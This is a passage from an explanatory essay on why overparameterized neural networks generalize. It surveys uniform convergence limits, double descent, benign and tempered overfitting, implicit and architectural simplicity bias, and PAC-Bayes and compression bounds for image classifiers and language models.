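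A trained neural network behaved the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes of points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell them apart. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. Its learned boundary was accurate almost everywhere but bulged around the training points. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn functions that are simple on a large scale and complicated on a very small one.

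These results have limits. The construction uses a classifier that does well in general but badly on one peculiar sample, which is the opposite of overfitting. It rules out two-sided bounds, which limit how far the test error can be above or below the training error, but a user only needs to know that the test error is not much higher. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that nearly all existing techniques rely on two-sided bounds, including some whose final statement is one-sided. Their examples also use no explicit regularization, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats their caution that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with weight decay.

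*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) accepts that the technique can fail for the trained function itself, and proposes applying it to a surrogate, a similar function that depends less on the details of the training data. Adding the differences in training error and test error between the two functions to the surrogate's bound then gives a bound for the original.

Their main example is modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's. The inputs are strings of bits, and the correct label depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The classifier is right on every input except the exact opposites of its training inputs, in which every bit is reversed. Those opposites form a data set on which it is almost always completely wrong, so ordinary uniform convergence fails. Negrea and colleagues get the surrogate by redrawing some of the bits in each training input at random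 and averaging over the resulting classifiers. This spreads the errors so thinly that the surrogate does not do badly on any data set. With 1,000 inputs of 40 bits each, redrawing 20 bits gives a bound of about 0.7% on the expected gap.

This shows that uniform convergence can be part of an explanation even when it is not enough by itself. But someone has to find a good surrogate for each problem, and in this example the true error was easy to calculate anyway. Negrea and colleagues also used a surrogate for a type of linear regression, namely the model that training would produce if the labels had no noise. They did not construct one for a deep network trained on photographs.

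### Limits on any bound

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no bound can be close to the true error for every training algorithm and every data source when the number of examples is at most half the VC dimension. Under this condition, any estimate based only on the training data, the hypothesis class and the trained function is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points for nearly half of the combinations of algorithm and data source. The CIFAR-10 classifier has far fewer training examples than half its VC dimension, by the rough count used above, and an error of 12.5 points would be almost as large as its entire gap.

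*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) contains a simple example of the difficulty, using a table of random bits. Suppose the table has 10 rows and 1,025 columns. One column always contains 1, and the others are fair coin tosses. An analyst who does not know which column is special picks the one with the most ones. About 37% of the time, exactly one of the coin-toss columns also contains ten ones. The analyst then has two identical columns to choose from, and the true rate of ones in the chosen column is equally likely to be 100% or 50%. No calculation on the ten rows can determine which, though a few new rows probably would.

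Knowing the training algorithm can help in estimating error on new data. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same function learns nothing, but its training error is an unbiased estimate of its error on new data. Gastpar and colleagues proved that there is often a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how accurately its error can be estimated. One of their cases involves parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd or even. If an algorithm learns a suitable subset of these functions well, no formula can estimate its error to within 25 percentage points for every data source.

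They suggest addressing this problem by making assumptions about the data and the algorithm together, and they recommend that future work concentrate on specific combinations. They also acknowledge that scholars disagree about which published bounds their theorems cover. The theorems do not affect estimates from held-out test data.

Feldman and colleagues found a case where the training data are enough to estimate a memorizing model's error on new inputs. Their model consists of a simple base classifier and a list of memorized exceptions. Its training error is always zero, so it can't be used for the estimate. But the model can only go wrong on inputs that it has not seen before and that the base classifier would get wrong. A good estimate of its error is therefore the share of training examples that the base classifier gets wrong and that occur only once in the data. If there are 3,000 such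 examples among 50,000, the estimate is 6%. The guarantee behind this estimate allows the model to memorize freely, but it requires the base classifier to come from a class of low VC dimension or to reveal little about the particular training sample.

### Did these papers end the field?

In 2026, users of the online forum LessWrong discussed the papers by Zhang and colleagues and by Nagarajan and Kolter. The post *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* describes the first as a bombshell that arguably signalled the theory's demise and the second as the final nail in the coffin. It emphasizes the finding that the newer bounds grew with the amount of data, and claims that nobody has yet produced the kind of result that could replace them. *Quick Paper Review*, another contribution, reports widespread pessimism about deep learning theory among people who build AI systems and academics,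 including some who used to work on it.

The post's title is broader than its claim. The post uses "deep learning theory" to mean the attempt to extend statistical learning theory to networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, with generalization bounds as the goal. One reader recommended Wilson in reply, who argues that other long-established frameworks do apply to deep networks. Simon and colleagues, whose paper prompted the review, expect progress from "learning mechanics", which would not need a guarantee for every function in the hypothesis class.

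## How can a network fit every training example and still predict well?

Classical bounds have to cover every function a network could use to fit its training data, but training ends with only one. Explaining why the network predicts well therefore requires knowing which of these functions training reaches and why it also works on new data. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning method to some of these functions rather than others. Researchers understand it best in linear models, where they can write a formula for the trained weights.

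### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured test error as models grew past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit all its training data. They began with two-layer networks that classified handwritten digits. They trained only the second layer, on 10,000 examples, and left the first at its random starting weights. As they added first-layer units, the test error fell and then rose, as textbooks predict. It peaked at 10,000 units, one per training example, where the classifier was useless. With still more units, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum, a pattern called double descent.

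Networks with one hidden layer gave a similar curve on 4,000 digits when all their weights were trained. Such a network has to match ten scores per digit, and the peak appeared near 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units. By the same rule, the threshold for CIFAR-10 would be 500,000 weights, and the small Inception network has more than three times as many. The threshold for ImageNet would be about a billion, which is more weights than many ImageNet networks have, so Belkin and colleagues think the old U-shaped curve still describes those networks. The rule is rough, though, since Zhang and colleagues got Inception V3 to fit over 95% of random ImageNet labels with far fewer than a billion weights.

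The peak arises because a model at the threshold has only one way to fit the data, and it must fit the noise too. Noise means any part of the labels that the model's features cannot account for. Suppose a linear model with two weights is trained on two examples, with inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). Both labels should be 1, but noise makes the second one 1.2. The only exact fit has weights −1 and 2, so for the input (1, 3) the model predicts 5 instead of 1. With extra features on which the two examples differ more, the model could account for the extra 0.2 with much smaller weights.

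A standard calculation shows the whole curve for a linear model with n examples and d independent Gaussian features. On average, noise adds d/(n − d − 1) times its own variance to the squared error on new inputs when the model is too small to fit the data exactly. When the model is larger than it needs to be, and one takes the exact fit with the smallest weights, the factor is n/(d − n − 1). For 100 examples this gives:

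| Weights | Error from noise, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 100 | no finite average |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

Belkin and colleagues explain the second descent in the same way. A larger model contains more functions that fit the data, and some of them are smoother and need smaller weights. In their experiments the weights were largest at the threshold and shrank beyond it. When they fitted a curve through ten points using 40 random features, the scaled length of the weight vector was about 695. With 4,000 features it was about 159, and the curve was visibly smoother.

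Nakkiran and colleagues demonstrated double descent in modern image classifiers in 2019. According to *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes over the data, with 15% of the training labels deliberately wrong. The second descent appeared both when they enlarged the network and when they trained it for longer. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) places the peak where a model is barely able to fit its training set, so adding data can push a model into the peak. For the linear model above with 110 weights, going from 50 to 100 examples raises the noise factor from 0.85 to 11.

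Many networks show no peak in test error, and *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that double descent is not universal in deep learning. Wrong labels make the peak higher and move it towards larger models, while early stopping, which ends training before the network fits every example, makes it less pronounced. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. It also occurs outside deep networks. Wilson traces it back three decades to work by Manfred Opper and reproduces it with a linear model. Double descent is therefore better evidence about the number of weights than about deep learning. It shows that test error need not keep rising with the number of weights, and that the size of the weights can matter more.

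### How a model can hide noise

The table above covers only the noise, but a model also has to recover the signal, the part of the labels that depends on the input. With 10,000 equally strong features, 100 examples determine the true weights in only 100 of 10,000 directions, so the smallest exact fit would contain little noise but also almost no signal. This fit predicts well only if a few features are much stronger than the rest and carry the signal.

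Suppose the correct output equals one strong feature with a typical size of 1. The model also has 10,000 weak features unrelated to the output, each with a typical size of 0.01. It trains on 100 examples, and each label contains random noise. Minimum-norm interpolation selects the weight vector with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit these labels exactly.

The signal follows the same rule in all 100 examples, and a single weight near 1 on the strong feature reproduces it. Reproducing it with weak features would take a longer weight vector, so the minimum-norm fit uses the strong feature for nearly all of the signal. The strong feature's weight is about 100/101, so the fit shrinks the signal by about 1%.

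One strong weight cannot match noise that differs in every example. But the 10,000 weak features form a pattern that is practically unique to each example, and fitting adds a small multiple of each example's pattern to the weak weights. On each example, every weak feature then supplies about a ten-thousandth of the noise. These contributions all have the same sign, so they add up to the full amount.

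On a new input, the contributions mostly cancel. The input's pattern of weak features overlaps with that of any one training example by only about 0.01, with a random sign. A hundred such overlaps typically add up to √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is the square root of 100/10,000. The weak features therefore add an error of about a tenth of the noise to the prediction. The strong feature's weight also has a random error of about a tenth of the noise, but it would have that error even without the weak features.

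The example stops working if the weak features are too large or too few. If their size is 0.1 instead of 0.01, they can reproduce the signal with small weights, and the signal on new inputs shrinks by half. If there are only 200 of them, the patterns of different examples overlap too much, and each new prediction contains about as much noise as a training label did.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out the general conditions for this kind of model. They call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy labels perfectly and still predicts nearly as well as possible. This requires three things:

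- the total variance of all the features, divided by that of the strongest one, must be small compared with the number of examples, or the signal is lost;
- the number of strong directions must also be small compared with the number of examples;
- the weak directions must be far more numerous than the examples and similar enough in strength to share the noise.

In the example with 10,000 weak features of size 0.01, the three quantities are 2, 1 and 10,000, compared with 100 examples. Bartlett and colleagues proved nearly matching upper and lower limits on the error, so the conditions are close to necessary as well as sufficient. Few distributions meet them when the number of features is infinite and their distribution stays fixed, because the variance of the k-th feature has to fall almost exactly like 1/k, with a logarithmic correction that keeps the total variance finite. Many more distributions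 meet the conditions when the number of features is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

The third condition reverses the classical warning, because in this setting a model that fits noisy labels exactly can predict well only if it has many more weights than examples. However, the theorem covers only linear regression with squared error, not deep networks.

### Tempered overfitting in real networks

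Deep networks trained on wrong labels usually do predict less accurately as a result. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by what happens to their error as the amount of data grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, and catastrophic if the method ends up no better than guessing. In tempered overfitting, the error settles above the lowest possible value but well below the error of guessing.

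A method that copies the label of the closest training example shows tempered overfitting. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random and the classes are otherwise easy to separate, the copied label is wrong about 10% of the time, no matter how many training examples there are.

Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a large image classifier, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They flipped various shares of the training labels and trained until the network fitted every label, including the flipped ones. The flipped labels caused extra errors on new photographs, and these errors did not disappear as the training set grew. This is tempered behaviour, although a finite experiment can only suggest what would happen with unlimited data. In a similar test on handwritten digits, a network trained for a single pass was benign, while one with the same architecture trained to a perfect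 fit was tempered. Since many developers stop training early, the networks people use may suffer less from noise than networks trained to a perfect fit.

The result is compatible with the theorem by Bartlett and colleagues because the settings differ. Mallinar and colleagues let the number of examples grow while the task stays the same, so eventually there are too many examples for the weak features to absorb the noise with little effect on predictions. In the worked case, with 5,000 examples instead of 100, about all of the noise would reach the predictions despite the 10,000 weak features.

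They also derived the error for kernel regression, which is equivalent to linear regression on a very large fixed set of features. If the variance of the k-th feature falls like k^−α, with α greater than 1, the excess error of an exact fit settles at α − 1 times the noise variance. For α = 1.5, the excess error is half the noise variance, so the overfitting is tempered.

### Gradient descent as the source of the bias

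The worked case assumed the minimum-norm fit. The survey *Deep learning* explains that gradient descent on a linear model produces this fit if the weights start at zero and the loss is the squared error. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weight vector is always one too. Only one exact fit has this form. Any other exact fit adds a part at right angles to all the training inputs, which makes the weight vector longer without changing any training prediction. This preference for small weights is an implicit bias, because the loss function doesn't penalize large ones.

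Classifiers usually train with a logistic loss, which never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing even after the classifier gets every training example right. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that gradient descent on a linear classifier then tends towards the maximum-margin solution, the boundary as far as possible from the closest training examples. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists this among results on implicit bias.

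The loss on a correctly classified example shrinks roughly like e^(−m), where m measures how clearly the classifier gets it right. An example with m = 10 therefore has about 22,000 times as much influence on the next training step as one with m = 20. The examples closest to the boundary dominate training, and the boundary slowly turns away from them, widening the margin between them and the boundary. With a wide margin, a new input can differ somewhat from the training examples and still fall on the correct side.

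For linear regression, there is a proof of each step in the explanation. Gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm fit, and Bartlett and colleagues proved when that fit predicts well. The survey *Deep learning* extends parts of this to two-layer networks that stay close enough to their starting weights to behave like linear models, and gives an exact formula for their double descent curve. But these networks' features hardly change during training, and deep networks seem to owe much of their success to learning new features.

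Nobody has proved either link for deep networks in general. Belkin and colleagues observed double descent in networks with fully trained weights, but they only conjectured the preference for small weights. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, reports a widespread belief that implicit bias is a key factor in generalization, but describes theoretical understanding of generalization as still limited.

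### Architecture as the source of the bias

Another explanation gives gradient descent a smaller role. If most of the weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions, then almost any training method that fits the data will probably find a simple function. This helps the network predict well when the correct rule is also fairly simple.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version of their 2023 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this on a problem small enough to measure. The inputs were the 128 possible strings of seven bits, each labelled 0 or 1, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, ways to label them all. The researchers trained networks with ten layers of 40 units on 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and one picked at random from these would do no better than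 chance on the test strings.

They drew an untrained network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 labels. The probability of a function fell roughly like 2^(−K), while the number of functions grows like 2^K. Ten more bits of complexity therefore means about a thousand times as many functions, each about a thousand times less likely. The two effects cancel, so the network produces simple and complex functions about equally often, even though nearly all functions are complex.

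The researchers weakened this bias by drawing the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions so outnumber simple ones that most draws gave a complex one. The researchers then trained both versions to zero error on the training data with the same variant of stochastic gradient descent. On unseen examples, the version with the weaker bias made far more errors when the target function was simple, and both versions did badly when it was very complex. The two versions had the same number of weights, the same training data and the same training error, so none of these can explain the difference.

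In another test, the researchers discarded every learned function above a certain complexity and then gradually raised the limit. The random picker made more errors each time the limit rose. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed once the limit passed the complexity of the target, because the network seldom produced the more complex functions that were now allowed.

Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the functions that training finds. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability that an untrained network computes a function of that complexity by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level fit the training data. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples with a probability of 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. The predictions agreed well with a thousand training runs, which suggests that gradient descent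 finds each function that fits the data with a probability roughly proportional to its share of weight space.

The evidence for images is less direct because the networks were too large for the researchers to repeat the full calculation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider starting distributions also gave more complex functions and more test errors. The researchers accept that gradient descent may add useful biases of its own, especially by letting a network learn features. In a later doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) argues that the match between training and random sampling holds for wide networks and links its breakdown to feature learning.

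### Drawing the weights at random

The most direct test of the architectural explanation is to remove gradient descent. "Guess and check" does this by repeatedly drawing all the weights at random until a draw fits the training data, which is feasible only for very small problems. Chiang and colleagues tried it in 2023 and reported that the resulting networks predicted about as well as those trained by gradient descent. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes this study and a later one by Peleg and Hein, who identified confounding factors in the first study's design. In Peleg and Hein's own experiments, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, most clearly in wide networks.

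Alexander and colleagues looked for a proof in a simpler setting, matrix factorization, where the network is a product of weight matrices. Its task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of the entries. In their experiments, the table had 25 entries and many tables fitted the 15 sums. The correct table had rank one, meaning all its rows were multiples of a single row.

They proved opposite results for width and depth. As the matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing weights once and ignoring the data. The entries of a product of very wide random matrices behave like independent random numbers, so matching the known sums gives no information about the rest of the table. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent succeeds in one such case, with two layers and no nonlinear rule, so gradient descent is necessary for good prediction in that case.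 But as the number of layers grows, the chance that guess and check fails shrinks in proportion to 1/depth. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so a deep factorization favours the right kind of table even before it is fitted to any data.

The theorem on width applies only to networks whose rule treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, which excludes the common rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. The theorem on depth applies only to networks with no nonlinear rule. So neither settles whether an image classifier needs gradient descent.

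Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result for networks that do replace negative numbers with zero. They assume that a small network, with width w and depth d, can compute the correct function, and draw the weights of a larger one, with width W and depth D, at random from all bounded settings that fit the data. There are many ways to place the small network inside the large one. If the surplus units always output zero, the weights leading out of them can have any value. Such settings therefore take up a relatively large volume of weight space, and a random draw will probably predict well once there are enough examples. The limit on the error is roughly

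w × d × W × D / n

apart from constants and logarithms. If some training labels are wrong, the limit gains a term that grows with their share, similar to tempered overfitting.

Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody trains networks by random drawing. They use it to isolate the effect of the architecture. A network with ten layers of 1,000 units has about ten million weights. If a network with three layers of ten units can compute the correct function, the product in the formula is 300,000, so the theorem requires far fewer examples than the larger network has weights. But with the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10, the limit would still be about 600%.

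## Can large networks now be given mathematical guarantees?

Another family of bounds, some of them decades old, differs from uniform convergence bounds in having a penalty that depends on the function that training finds. If one of these bounds gives a useful number for a large network, existing theory would account for at least part of the network's success, which would undermine step 4 of the argument.

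### A separate penalty for each function

The simplest of these is the countable-hypothesis bound. Before seeing any data, one gives every function h in the class a weight P(h), such that all these weights add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

for every function in the class. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each function separately and allows each one a probability δ × P(h) of having a misleadingly low training error. These probabilities add up to at most δ. A function with a large P(h) gets a larger share of the permitted failures, so its penalty is smaller. If all functions have the same weight, 1/|H|, this is essentially the uniform convergence bound for a finite class.

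The set of weights P is called a prior, although it need not express anyone's beliefs. Wilson points out that a badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not false. The only strict condition is that the prior must not depend on the data. Otherwise one could train a network first and then give it all the weight, and the penalty would almost vanish for any network.

File size gives a suitable prior. Suppose a fixed program turns compressed files into networks, and no valid file is the beginning of another. If a file of k bits has weight 2^(−k), the weights of all valid files add up to at most 1, and ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.693 × k. The bound is valid even if a shorter file exists for the same network. Wilson's recipe is to train a model by any method, measure its training error and the size of its stored file, and put both into the formula.

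For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term depends on file size as follows.

| Size of the file | Added term |
|---|---|
| 52,780,864 bits (32 per weight) | 19 |
| 1,649,402 bits (1 per weight) | 3.4 |
| 166,000 bits (as many as the labels need) | 1.07 |
| 8,000 bits | 0.24 |
| 1,400 bits | 0.10 |

Stored in the ordinary way, the small Inception network gets the same vacuous bound as before, 1,900%. If someone could compress it to 8,000 bits (one kilobyte), or one bit for every 206 weights, and the compressed version got 5% of the training photographs wrong, its test error would be at most 29% with 95% probability.

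A compressed network whose file is as large as the labels gets no guarantee, because the file could simply contain the labels. Random labels almost never have a much shorter description, so a network that fits them all can't be compressed much below 166,000 bits, and its bound is vacuous. True labels may allow a far smaller file. The bound can therefore distinguish between true and random labels, which VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot.

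### Distributions over weights

A file has to specify one network exactly, even if many nearby settings of the weights would work equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") take advantage of this freedom. They use a distribution P over the weights, fixed in advance, and a second distribution Q, chosen after training. In place of ln(1/P(h)) they have the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q departs from P. One common version is

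average test error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) )

where both averages are over networks drawn from Q.

Suppose P spreads evenly over 1,000 possible values of one weight. If Q puts all its probability on one value, the weight adds ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the divergence. If 100 of the values work equally well, Q can spread evenly over them, and the weight adds only ln 10, or 2.3. If the weight hardly affects the loss, Q can spread over nearly all 1,000 values, and the weight adds almost nothing.

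Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to get what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with many more weights than examples. They trained their networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. After ordinary training, they gave each weight its own normal distribution and used gradient descent to adjust the centres and widths to make the bound as low as they could. They centred the prior on the random starting weights.

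For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, and the upper bound on test error was 16.1%. For one with 2.4 million weights, the bound was 22.3%. For a network of the smaller size trained on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous.

These guarantees cover a stochastic network, which draws new weights from Q for every prediction. The smaller stochastic network had a measured test error of about 3.4%, while the original network it was derived from had 1.8%. The bound was almost five times the stochastic network's error and did not apply to the original network. Dziugaite and Roy say that going back from the stochastic network to an ordinary one may require additional structure.

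### Compressed image classifiers

Compression gives guarantees for networks with fixed weights. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used a standard method to train and then compress a network for ImageNet. The resulting upper limit on error was 96.5%, barely better than the 99.9% error of guessing, and the paper calls its bounds "far from tight". It estimates that compressing the network to 30 kibibytes, about a tenth of the size achieved, would be enough for a sharp bound if the network had 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy. By the formula above, the limit would then be about 36%, compared with a test error of 30%.

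Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, got much smaller files by restricting training itself. They wrote the weights as

θ = θ₀ + A w

where θ₀ is the random starting point, A is a fixed random matrix and w is a comparatively short list of numbers. Training changes only w. The file doesn't need to contain θ₀ or A, because a program can regenerate both from a random seed. The researchers also rounded the entries of w to a few values and gave the commonest values the shortest codes. Their best MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes.

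They computed each bound twice, once with a prior that used none of the training data and once with a prior trained on part of it.

| Data | Error of guessing | Bound, prior without training data | Bound, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The figures in the last column are impressive but explain little. To get them, the researchers first trained a network on one part of the data and centred the prior on the result. They then computed the bound using only the other part, which is legitimate because the prior does not depend on that part. But nearly all the learning had already happened by then, and the final network hardly differed from the prior, so the bound was little more than an ordinary check on held-out data. Lotfi and colleagues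 conclude that such bounds do not explain the learning that went into the prior, and that the first set of bounds is more informative. Wilson, a co-author, later cited the 16.6% figure as evidence that these bounds can be surprisingly tight, but 58.2% is the relevant figure for explaining why networks generalize.

Even a loose bound can help explain differences between networks. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, with a fully connected network that also had 500,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was more compressible and had the better bound. It lost this advantage when they shuffled the pixels, and when they shuffled the labels, every bound was 100%. Compressed size would therefore at least predict the direction of the 33-point difference in test accuracy between the small Inception network and its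 fully connected counterpart.

They also found that the randomness of small batches made little difference. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with small batches had a bound of 74.7%, and one trained on all the examples at every step had 75.3%.

All these figures apply to networks that the researchers trained to be compressible. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether one can extend the guarantee to an uncompressed network by relating it closely enough to its compressed version. They also don't claim that a network that is hard to compress will predict badly.

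### Language models

Tokens in the same document depend on one another, so the standard formula does not apply to them directly. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) therefore treated each document as a single example, which leaves far fewer examples than tokens. It got the first non-vacuous bounds for language models by extreme compression. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues point out in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) that the compressed models covered by these bounds wrote ungrammatical text.

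The 2024 paper uses a theorem that allows each token to depend on the earlier ones. The theorem bounds the average error on the tokens the source would produce if it drew each next token again after the same preceding text. For example, the training text might contain "harbour" after "the ship left the", but a second draw might give "port".

The researchers used published versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model family, that store about two bits per weight. From 1.2 trillion tokens of text, they calculated that the model's first choice for the next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time for the version with 7 billion weights and 58.3% for the one with 70 billion. Random guessing would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time. The bound is worse for the larger model because its file is ten times as big, which raises the penalty in the formula from about 6 percentage points to about 20.

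These bounds cover the two-bit models, which write good text, but they do not cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that most contexts allow many continuations, so a model can't do well just by remembering the one it saw. They also checked that the bounds reflect more than simple word statistics. The best bound for GPT-2 was 7.6 bits per token, while models that predict only from the last few tokens got no lower than 10.5.

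In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found bounds that improve as models grow. They took each Pythia model at the point in training when it had processed about 20 tokens per weight, and stored its weights at 4 bits each. Because the ratio of tokens to weights stays the same, the largest part of the penalty doesn't grow with the model. Two smaller parts shrink because larger models' losses vary less and rounding their weights reduces accuracy less.

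For a typical case with 3 bits per weight, they put the whole penalty at about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats, and guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11. The guarantee applies to a rounded model whose predictions are mixed with a small amount of random guessing, and it again covers only the contexts in the training text. Moreover, step 1 of the argument is false for these models.

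Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model takes in during training. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits each token in a code based on the current model, and both then train on that token. By the end, the receiver has the whole text and the trained model. The number of bits sent, minus the number needed to send the same text with the trained model, is a rough upper limit on the information in the model. For Pythia, this limit grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so it was lower per weight in larger models. At these sizes, though, counting the bits in the rounded weights still gave better bounds.

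### A guarantee for the network as trained

If the goal is only to estimate the error rate, a held-out test is still better than a mathematical bound. For the small Inception network, the test gives an error rate of 14.25%, accurate to within about 0.7 points. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for networks as significantly weaker than such estimates.

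Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, build held-out data into a bound that covers an ordinary trained network, with no compression and no random weights. They divide the training set into five parts and train an additional network on four of them. They then classify each photograph in the fifth part by a vote among its nearest neighbours, where distance depends on the values in that network's last hidden layer. The bound is the sum of three measured quantities, each with a small margin for chance:

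- the error of the neighbour vote on the held-out part;
- how often the vote and the additional network disagree there;
- how often the additional network and the one trained on all the data disagree on other, unlabelled photographs.

ResNet-50 got a bound of 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100. Lotfi and colleagues got much higher bounds in 2022, 58.2% and 94.6%, but the comparison is not quite fair because they used no held-out data. One could also measure the additional network's error directly on the held-out part, and this error can't be larger than the sum of the first two measured quantities, so the neighbour vote adds nothing to the guarantee itself.

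It is useful for diagnosis. When Göring and colleagues destroyed the grouping of classes in the hidden layer, the network still fitted all its training data but no longer generalized. This suggests that the grouping matters for good predictions, but doesn't explain how training creates the grouping.

### Did generalization need rethinking?

Wilson concludes that understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, "and it never did". In the extended 2021 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues repeated that they knew of no precise measure by which large networks are simple. Wilson's answer is compressed size, which also meets their own criterion that a good measure should differ between natural and randomized data. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, the divergence was 39 times as large for random labels as for true ones, in networks of nearly the same size.

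Wilson is right about the framework, since the PAC-Bayes theorem dates from 1999. But a framework gives no guarantee for a network until someone uses it to calculate a bound, and in 2016 nobody had a non-vacuous bound for networks like these. So the claim by Zhang and colleagues was fair when they first made it that year. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues got what they say was the first such bound for CIFAR-10 without training the prior on part of the data. Even now, the measured file sizes are for specially trained or rounded networks, and nobody has shown that the small Inception network, as Zhang and colleagues trained it, would fit into a kilobyte.

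Wilson also writes that recent bounds become tighter with larger models. That is true of the Pythia results but not of Llama 2, whose 70-billion-weight model had the worst bound of the three sizes tested. The compression bounds for image classifiers were also tighter for networks with fewer weights, though larger networks tend to predict better.

Other measures have proved unreliable. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, report that small changes in training that barely affect a network's performance can greatly change many measures computed from its weights. One widely respected PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to these changes but did not reflect differences in the complexity of the data at all.

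They found that another PAC-Bayes bound does capture these differences. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. If that probability were e^(−5000) for CIFAR-10, the penalty would be about 22 percentage points. But this bound covers networks drawn at random from those that fit, so it is informative about trained networks only if gradient descent finds similar functions.

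A more basic reply to Wilson is that none of these theorems explains why training produces compressible networks. The countable-hypothesis bound holds for any function that has low training error and fits in a small file, however it was found. The same architecture can also fit random labels, so something about photographs, architecture and gradient descent must lead to compressible solutions when the labels are true. The bound takes that compressibility as given. Finzi and colleagues, who include Wilson, concede that their information argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low".

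Wilson's proposed explanation is that large networks are biased towards simple functions and that real data have a simple structure. But the evidence for this bias comes from experiments, such as those with random weights, not from the bounds.

Step 4 is therefore too broad. Existing theory gives non-trivial guarantees for some networks with far more weights than examples, and it links good predictions to short descriptions. It has not yet produced a bound near 14.25% for the small Inception network without held-out data, or derived the network's compressibility from how it was trained. Zhao wrote in 2026 that the success of deep learning still exceeds "the explanatory reach of any single classical framework".

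## What do theories of the training process explain?

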